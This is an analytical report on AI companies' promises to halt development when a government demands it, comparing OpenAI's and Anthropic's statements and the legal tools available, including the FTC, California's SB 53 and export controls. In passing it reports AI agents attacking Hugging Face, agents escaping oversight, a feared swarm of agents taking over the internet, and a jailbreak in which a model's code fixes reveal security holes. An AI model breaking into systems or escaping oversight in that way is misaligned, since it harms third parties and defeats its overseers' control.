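# AI companies' promises to halt development when a government demands it: meaning and credibility

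## What does it mean to promise a halt when a government demands one?

The leaders of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems now speak openly about slowing or stopping that work, and some of what they say concerns governments. In March 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, placed "a democratically elected government" above "unelected private companies", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, called for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

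A halt promise is a company's statement that it will stop development or deployment if a government demands it. Altman was describing who has authority over whom, and Amodei was asking lawmakers for a power that would bind his competitors as well as his own company. Neither remark quite amounts to a halt promise, because a person can hold either view and still fight a particular demand.

### Models, weights and releases

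A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and it is usually very expensive to train. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes a nearly identical definition used by governments at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which covers models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This definition shifts as the field advances, which makes it awkward to write into a rule. Anthropic's proposal for legislation, published in June 2026, uses a fixed threshold instead. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a computer performs) and that also meet a financial test, which they can do by earning more than $500 million from AI, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay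 reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Companies first pretrain a model on a huge dataset, which gives it its basic abilities and is the longest and most expensive stage, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains. They then train it further, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The result is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. Development means all of this work, including the use of a model in the company's own research. Deployment means making a model available to users, either outside customers or the company's own staff and systems.

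Stopping a training run does much more than stopping a release, because it leaves no model to steal or use. A company that withholds a finished model from customers still has the weights. Thieves can steal them, staff can work with them, and the company can use the model to help build the next one.

In September 2026 Altman acknowledged that the industry's older safety frameworks (companies' published policies on which risks would make them add safeguards or stop) dealt mainly with releasing finished models and did not cover what happens during development. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to raise capability significantly. The gap had already mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face (凤凰网科技, *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？*,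 2026). OpenAI was running those agents itself, so a ban on selling the model to customers would not have affected them.

Amodei's requests to lawmakers changed in the same way during 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous deployments. By the end of November he wanted it to be able to block training too, under set conditions, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. This rule addresses a case between deployment and training, in which a model has no outside users but is already being used to develop the next generation. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version itself.

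A company can withdraw a released model only while it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Once it has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

### What sets off the halt

Promises to halt development differ most in what triggers them. Public discussion tends to conflate three triggers: the company's own finding of danger, a matching halt by rivals, and a government's demand.

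Most of the existing promises depend on the company's own judgement. At Seoul, sixteen companies undertook to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The companies were to set those thresholds themselves, with input from governments where appropriate. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a similar promise. Amodei (2026) makes another in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely, but adds in a parenthesis that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find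 out that he was wrong. The objection is fair, because the people who decide whether the danger is real would also bear the losses from stopping. Still, a company can act on its own finding at once, and companies sometimes do. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September.

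A promise can also depend on what competitors do. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead of any company that stopped alone. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, the company said a real pause would need several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone can verify. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how this could work. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and the other developers are notified and pause similar work. The first developer then studies the failure and adds safeguards, and work resumes only once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.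 Antitrust law is a large obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Amodei has asked Washington for a waiver, while Altman says OpenAI need not wait for one before it starts.

A promise to halt only if rivals do too requires nothing of a company while any rival declines, but it can still be informative. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. A yes would mean competition is the real obstacle, and a no would mean he has other reasons to keep building.

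A company that promises to halt when a government demands it agrees to stop regardless of its own opinion or its rivals' behaviour. The promise makes a difference when the company disagrees with the government, because a company that already thought its model too dangerous would have its own reason to stop. A government can also make the same demand of every company within its reach, which weakens the complaint about rivals racing ahead.

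A government can also decline to demand a halt. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that companies that believe their technology is unsafe should just stop and do not need anyone to force them, according to 凤凰网科技. Amodei, by contrast, wants the state to be able to halt development. If both keep to those positions, companies that promised to halt on demand may not face a demand for a long time.

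### Orders and requests

A government's demand can be an order, which is given under a legal power with a penalty for disobeying, or a request, which has no legal penalty behind it.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export law, the kind that requires permission before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals, to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public for a time, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). The same month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI began with a limited preview.

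Promising to obey government orders adds little, because the law already requires obedience. A company can usefully promise to comply quickly, without going to court or moving the work abroad. In *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, Villasenor (2023) predicted that opponents would immediately challenge any US moratorium on training in court. He also found that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to impose one. Where a government lacks that authority, a promise to obey lawful orders does not commit a company to halt training.

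A promise to grant requests commits a company to much more, since it gives up the freedom to refuse, which companies do use. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic over the limits the company places on military use of its models, and Amodei replied, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request", as quoted in OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The dispute did not concern a halt, but the Pentagon had made threats over Anthropic's contract, which illustrates how refusing a request can hurt a company even when refusing breaks no law. A company that gives in to that sort of pressure has still granted a request.

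### What a halt promise has to specify

For each step of their scheme, Alaga and Schuett ask when developers pause, which activities they pause, who monitors them, and when they may resume. A government's demand raises further questions, and together these questions divide the promise into six parts.

1. Who may demand the halt?
2. In what form must the demand come?
3. What stops?
4. For how long, and what ends it?
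5. Who checks?
6. What follows a breach?

Consider a sentence that a chief executive might say in an interview: "We will stop if the government tells us to."

"The government" could mean almost anyone in public office. The signatories at Seoul included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, and each firm has a government at home and several more where it does business. When Altman said in March 2026 that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies", Gizmodo responded with an article titled *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* Different offices within one government can also make separate demands. The request about GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices, and then the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Altman to advise against even the staggered launch before other agencies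 could sign off, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. If the White House had approved the launch and Lutnick had objected, a company bound by our sentence would not have known whom to obey.

Lutnick's call also raises the question of whether advice over the telephone counts as "telling". A company that wanted to launch could call it an opinion and wait for a written instruction or one backed by statute. The meaning of "telling" determines whether the promise covers requests or only orders, and an interviewer would be unlikely to ask about it.

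In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, "stop" could refer to any of four activities: developing the model in question and similar ones, deploying them, giving customers access to similar models already on sale, and publishing related research. They are less certain whether developers should also stop the research itself. Real pauses have been narrower. UA.News notes that Anthropic delayed pretraining one model but continued smaller internal research. Companies could also slow down, which their leaders began calling "pacing" in 2026. Altman has said explicitly that pacing does not mean stopping.

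The sentence has no end date. Other proposals set a fixed period, such as the pause of at least six months that an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, or require the model to pass a safety test. A test can be impossible to pass. In June 2026 the Trump administration said that Fable could return once Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's refusals. The post *AI #173* argues that this was hopeless because Fable would repair security holes in a program when a user asked, and the user could work out from the repair what the hole had been. According to the post, Anthropic could prevent this only by making Fable much worse at writing code, which would leave the temporary halt with no reachable end.

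The chief executive does not mention inspection either. Villasenor expected that a moratorium would rely on companies certifying their own compliance, and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect unless a whistleblower came forward. Alaga and Schuett suggest giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. But thezvi reports that the evaluators have had less access than that because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

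By default, a company that breaks its promise faces only embarrassment, though it can sign a contract that makes it liable, and legislatures can set fines. The Seoul pledge included neither liability nor fines. It carried no legal weight and defined no specific risk thresholds, according to Sloan (2024) in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*. Similarly, OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 for shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, does not specify what would happen to a company that broke the limits or who would verify compliance, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

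A cautious lawyer could fill in the six parts so that the promise requires almost nothing of the company: "If a US federal agency issues a binding order that names one of our models, we will withhold that model from outside customers until the order expires or a court sets it aside." A bolder company might write: "On a written request from the Secretary of Commerce, we will suspend within one day every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and all research use of the resulting models, for up to 90 days. An outside auditor with access to our computing logs will publish whether we did so, and if we did not, we will forfeit a bond of a stated size." The chief executives of both companies could truthfully say in public that they will stop if the government tells them to.

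## What have AI companies said they would do?

No frontier developer appears to have made a standing written promise to halt training if a government demands it. A safety framework or a testing agreement with a government agency could still contain one. Company leaders talked about slowing down for much of 2026, in essays, posts, interviews and one open letter, but none of their main public statements includes that promise.

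Their statements fall into three kinds, which news reports often run together:

- "We would obey." The company accepts that a government's decision about its models is final, even when it thinks the decision mistaken.
- "Government should have this power." The company asks lawmakers to let a public authority block or halt models. Until they do, the company has committed itself to nothing. Once they do, it has to obey whether or not it ever asked for the law.
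- "We would slow if others did." The company will act when its rivals act, and the government comes in as a broker or referee.

Some executives have also said that they are slowing down already, on their own judgement.

To compare these statements, suppose the US Commerce Secretary writes to every American frontier developer, asking each to suspend its large training runs for 90 days. The letter cites no statute, so it is a request, not an order. Could a company refuse without breaking its promise?

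### OpenAI

Altman has come closest to saying that his company would obey. In early March 2026, while OpenAI was renegotiating the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models, he wrote in a public Q&A on X that he was "terrified" by the prospect of AI companies acting as though they were more powerful than the government, Semafor reported. He was discussing military use of AI, and none of the reported remarks concern halting a model.

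Altman also set a limit to his deference to the government in the same session. He pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", and he called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". He would therefore follow his own reading of the Constitution over a statute. This exception may never matter for a halt, because a request to stop training raises no question of surveillance.

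On 2 June 2026, OpenAI argued in a blueprint for federal legislation that democratically elected governments should determine the pace and rules of AI development, rather than any single company or interest group, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). This is a statement that government should have this power, and a broad one, since the pace of development includes training as well as releases. Until a government sets the pace, OpenAI can also use this principle to justify carrying on, by saying that slowing down is not its decision to make.

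Altman gave up that defence over the summer. On 29 July he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 12 September he wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by large firms to get rules written in their favour (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

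A day later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait. He wrote that he would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that OpenAI could start pacing before any law or antitrust exemption was in place, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He wanted to keep the technology's capabilities from getting "ahead of alignment and monitoring", meaning efforts to make models do what their developers intend and to watch what they do. In the same posts he distinguished pacing from stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* (2026).

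Measured by the six parts of a halt promise, Altman's September position is thin:

1. Nobody outside the company may demand anything.
2. No form of demand is needed, since OpenAI acts by itself.
3. No activity stops. OpenAI adds a step, the safety case, before big training runs.
4. The delay lasts as long as the safety work takes.
5. Embedded evaluators would check, and Altman said that he was also "excited by ideas like independent auditors".
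6. A breach has no stated consequence.

The entry for checking is the strongest and a real change from March. The other entries describe a company that has decided to be more careful, which is welcome but gives the government no say.

If the Commerce Secretary's letter arrived, Altman would find it awkward to refuse, because he has said that companies should not act as though they outrank the government. But he could reply that OpenAI was already pacing its development and had always said that pacing did not mean stopping. Complying and refusing would both be consistent with these statements, so OpenAI could refuse and face little more than some critical headlines.

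### Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders have written more about halting than anyone else in the industry, and they have changed what they ask for several times. The closest any company has come to a written promise is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark published on 4 June 2026. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They wrote that if there were systems for checking that developers everywhere had really stopped, "we [Anthropic] expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

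That sentence has two conditions, and neither is met. The checking systems do not exist, although Anthropic said it would help build them, and the other developers have not stopped. "We expect" is a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour rather than a promise, and "slow down or temporarily pause" lets the company slow down without pausing. The pause would also depend on what rivals do. A government could help arrange it, but a government's demand would not trigger it.

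Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they left all three open. They conceded that a single laboratory could pause at once, without anyone's agreement, but argued that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which company was in front without starting a wider public discussion. Anthropic therefore accepts that it could stop alone but has judged that doing so would do too little good.

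The Fudan analysts complained that Anthropic had "offered only a vague willingness to participate", and that it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after calling for the option of a pause. They are right about the vagueness, but the releases are weaker evidence of bad faith, because Anthropic had said it would slow down if others did, and others had not.

Later that month, Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should be able to block the release of a model that fails safety testing, or reverse a release that has already happened. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval to fly. The power would cover only deployment, and only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

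Amodei wanted the power to come with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He had reason to, since the Pentagon had spent the winter threatening his company over a contract. He also worried in the essay that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". In March, Altman worried about companies that act as though they outrank governments. Amodei worries about the government as well, so he is unlikely ever to offer a plain "we would obey". His conditions show that the demands Anthropic would treat as legitimate are those that rest on a technical assessment of one of the four dangers.

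On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that he was persuaded because AI was advancing much faster now that it was helping to build itself, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted to give companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

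His plan had three measures, and Anthropic firmly committed only to the first, which was to admit embedded evaluators immediately and unilaterally. Limits on the rate of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries and government help with the legal obstacles. A worldwide arrangement would need the cooperation of authoritarian governments, above all China's. The plan left the question of what development would stop to negotiations that had not begun.

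Amodei also said that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, because "if we slow down by more than this amount" the Chinese projects would pull ahead, as Berkowitz quotes him. A company that wanted to resist a long halt could use this argument and say that the lead was shorter than the government believed. An official would find that claim hard to rebut, because estimates of the lead depend partly on what the companies disclose about their best models.

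Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that by 30 November, when the second part of the essay appeared, Amodei had extended his request from releases to training and to companies' internal use of their models. He said the law was necessary because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as thezvi quotes him. That reasoning applies to Anthropic's own statements too. Diario TI also reports that he presented Anthropic's voluntary measures, including the six-week delay to its next model, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic can end these measures at any time, though Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise them over time.

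The November essay also gives readers less reason to expect that Anthropic would join a verified worldwide pause. In June Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, but in November Amodei rejected the idea of a pause. Anthropic's leaders may see no conflict here, because a short pause for a specific purpose differs from an indefinite one. But only one of Amodei's reasons, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, would no longer apply if every country verifiably stopped together. If AI has great benefits and companies can build it safely, as he also argued, then a pause is a loss even when everyone joins it.

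The Commerce Secretary's letter would therefore not oblige Anthropic to do anything. It would go only to American companies, so Anthropic could ask whether any Chinese developer was close enough to the frontier to count. It would come without a statute or a test result, and Amodei's legislative proposals involve both. Amodei's promise to stop in the November essay depends on him changing his mind. Anthropic might still agree voluntarily to a 90-day suspension, although that is more than twice the six-week minimum it set for its own delay.

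### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Amodei and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording.

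The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

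The signatories want Washington to help build a mechanism for slowing or stopping AI development, but they do not call for government control. They do not say who could use the mechanism, when, or for how long, and they do not promise to comply if someone did. Their reasoning is closer to "we would slow if others did", since they accept that no company can realistically slow down alone.

That last point is hard to reconcile with what two of the letter's supporters said elsewhere. Anthropic had written in June that a pause by one company was "achievable immediately". In September Altman announced that OpenAI would start slowing down without waiting for the law to change. A company might be able to manage a modest slowdown but not a pause. But once both companies had slowed down on their own, neither could argue that it was unable to act until Washington did.

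The signatures of Zhao and Dragan do not necessarily commit their employers, and a chief scientist does not normally decide whether a company obeys a government. The letter is good evidence that senior technical staff at Meta and Google would like a way to slow down, but it does not show what their companies would do.

### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Two other AI leaders replied to Amodei's September essay on the day he published it. Elon Musk, whose AI company is SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" and that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

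Berkowitz concluded that "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves", which overstates what Musk and Hassabis said. Amodei had described a danger, made a commitment on behalf of Anthropic, asked for regulation and proposed talks with China, and "Dario is right" could refer to any of these. Altman followed his reply with a specific pledge to match the embedded evaluators. But as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, even together his reply and Musk's do not fully endorse the plan.

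Hassabis's caveat matters more than his praise, because the details that need working through are the six parts of a halt promise. Neither he nor Musk specified any of them. If the Commerce Secretary wrote to their companies demanding a halt, both companies could refuse without contradicting either man's reply.

There is even less evidence of what Meta and Microsoft would do. Meta's chief scientist signed the staff letter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies whose proposals for government intervention contain less detail and fewer explicit limits than Amodei's. Meta, Microsoft, Google and xAI all signed the pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It is the only statement by these four companies that mentions stopping, but stopping would depend on each company's own judgement, not on a government's demand.

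### Chinese developers

One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, also signed the Seoul pledge, but most Chinese participants in the 2026 debate have not been developers. Berkowitz wrote in September that no one in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The Fudan analysts were calmer but also sceptical, arguing that the means of verifying a pause did not exist.

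A hostile newspaper article is poor evidence of how a Chinese laboratory would respond to its own government, but it matters for the American statements because several of them depend on China. Anthropic would pause if others near the frontier verifiably paused, and Amodei would slow down by no more than the American lead over China. As long as no leading Chinese developer offers to join, Anthropic can cite both conditions as reasons to keep going. A company could keep a promise to halt at its own government's demand whatever happened in China.

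### Who has said what

The table sorts the main statements by kind. "Own judgement" marks those in which the company itself decides whether to slow or stop.

| Company | Speaker and date | Position | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, March 2026 | Companies should not act as if they had more power than the government | Nearest to "we would obey", but he did not mention a halt |
| OpenAI | Company blueprint, June 2026 | Elected governments should set the pace and rules of AI development | "Government should have this power" |
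| OpenAI | Altman, September 2026 | OpenAI will pace its work now, and pacing is not stopping | Own judgement |
| Anthropic | Favaro and Clark, June 2026 | Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if others verifiably did | "We would slow if others did" |
| Anthropic | Amodei, June 2026 | Government should be able to block or reverse unsafe releases | "Government should have this power", for deployment |
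| Anthropic | Amodei, September 2026 | Companies should pace development; Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Own judgement for the evaluators; the rest depends on others |
| Anthropic | Amodei, November 2026 | Regulators should be able to block training and internal use too | "Government should have this power", for development and deployment |
| Anthropic | Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely | Own judgement |
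| Several companies | Staff letter, July 2026; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Washington should support work on tools for pacing AI development | Nearest to "we would slow if others did" |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, September 2026 | Amodei's direction is correct, with details to work out | General support for pacing |
| xAI | Musk, September 2026 | "Dario is right" | General support for pacing |
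| Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu AI | Seoul pledge, May 2024 | They will not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep within their own thresholds | Own judgement |

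## Is the promise legally binding, and what can governments order without it?

A chief executive's promise in an essay or on X is not a contract. Nobody gives the company anything in return for it, so nobody can sue for breach in the ordinary way. American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise when someone reasonably relied on it and lost something, but it is hard to say who would have relied on a halt promise in that sense. On 29 September 2026, after technology leaders signed voluntary commitments at the White House, President Trump was asked whether the document was binding and said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

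Consumer protection law gives a broken promise more weight, because a regulator can treat a company's false public statement about itself as deception even without a contract.

### Broken promises as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone.

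Since the late 1990s the FTC has used this test against companies that broke their promises, mostly about privacy. Typically a company published a policy against sharing customers' data and then shared it, and the FTC treated the policy as a false claim about the service. Facebook settled such a case in 2011.

Most of these cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company admits nothing but agrees to stop the practice and accept outside assessments, often for 20 years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can seek heavy penalties if the company then breaks an order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated an earlier consent order. The FTC's power to win refunds is also limited, because the Supreme Court took away its main way of doing so in court in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

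A few settlements have applied to the technology itself. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo app company, agreed to delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures, after the FTC accused it of misleading those users. The FTC could ask for something similar if a company kept training after promising to stop and produced a model it had said it would not build. That argument is untested, and a frontier developer would fight much harder to keep its model than Everalbum did.

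A halt promise would also be hard to enforce under this body of law. The FTC would have to show that the promise was material to customers' decisions, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to stop training if the Commerce Secretary asks. A business that has built its own software on a model might even prefer a supplier that was less likely to halt. A reasonable reader would not take a forecast like Anthropic's "we expect that we would" as a firm commitment. A company can also openly withdraw a promise before acting against it, which makes it much harder to show that the company misled anyone.

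Only the FTC can bring a Section 5 case, so enforcement depends on what the administration in power wants. If it had demanded a halt, it would have good reason to pursue a company that promised to stop and then refused, but it would probably not bring a case if it wanted faster AI development.

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell its shares to the public, and investors who buy them could sue over material false statements in the offering documents. But a halt promise would matter to investors mainly as a warning that revenue could stop. If the company broke the promise and kept earning, most of them would have little reason to complain.

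### The FTC inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the FTC was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The investigation followed several incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. It also covers METR, a research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse such incidents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026).

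On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, which a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to about 50 pages for each company. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that they asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

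By 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had set no date for the testimony, according to Infobae. The investigation could end without a case.

The request for marketing materials bears on promises because the FTC builds a deception case by comparing a company's public claims about safety with its internal records of incidents. But the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has put more emphasis on harm. He told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the damage their chatbots do, and that the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. His remarks suggest an unfairness case, for which the FTC must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Neither approach has so far involved a promise to halt. A consent order could still matter for later promises, because the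 FTC could seek penalties if the company violated the order by misstating its safety practices.

### California's rule on a company's own framework

California law is more specific. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since the start of 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

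SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Breaking the framework is a separate violation, so the state can act even if the company never lied about it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption before the bill passed.

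The legal force of a halt promise therefore depends largely on where the company makes it. If the promise is in the company's published framework, a refusal to halt breaks the law. If the chief executive makes it in an interview, the state would have to argue that the remark misled people about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and a chief executive who meant it at the time could rely on the good-faith exemption. The ban on false statements would be more useful after a demand, if the company falsely claimed to have stopped training. Staff who work on catastrophic risk could report the lie to the attorney general, and SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate.

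A company can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer that received an unwelcome demand could amend its framework the same day, refuse the demand, and publish its justification up to 30 days later. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to fall under the rule.

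An allegation against OpenAI is already testing California's AI safety law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that would place each new model in a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories, including loss of control. It then released three models or previews without assigning any tiers, according to an analysis by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and it had assessed the models under a different internal framework. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules but then have to follow them. If the complaint is right, and each release counts as one violation, OpenAI could face up to $3 million in penalties.

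California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, but he relied on older laws. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general ban on unfair business practices and its public nuisance statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the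 Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

If Bonta wins, companies will know that a court can treat assurances about internal testing as business claims, even though customers never see that work. The case could also lead to an order about development. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reports. "Abatement" means ending the nuisance, so a judge who agreed that unsafe testing was a public nuisance could in principle forbid it until OpenAI had fixed the safeguards. That order would come at the end of a lawsuit, or after a contested hearing for a temporary order.

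### Export controls

The strongest American power over a released model comes from trade law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but also matter for national security. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, and exporters need a licence to send them to certain countries. A licence requirement can also depend on the recipient or the intended use.

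The bureau can act without a general rule by telling a single company in a letter that a particular export now requires a licence because of the risk of a prohibited use or user. Nvidia received one of these "is informed" letters in August 2022 that restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. Such a letter binds the company without public notice or a comment period, and the government can refuse to grant the licence.

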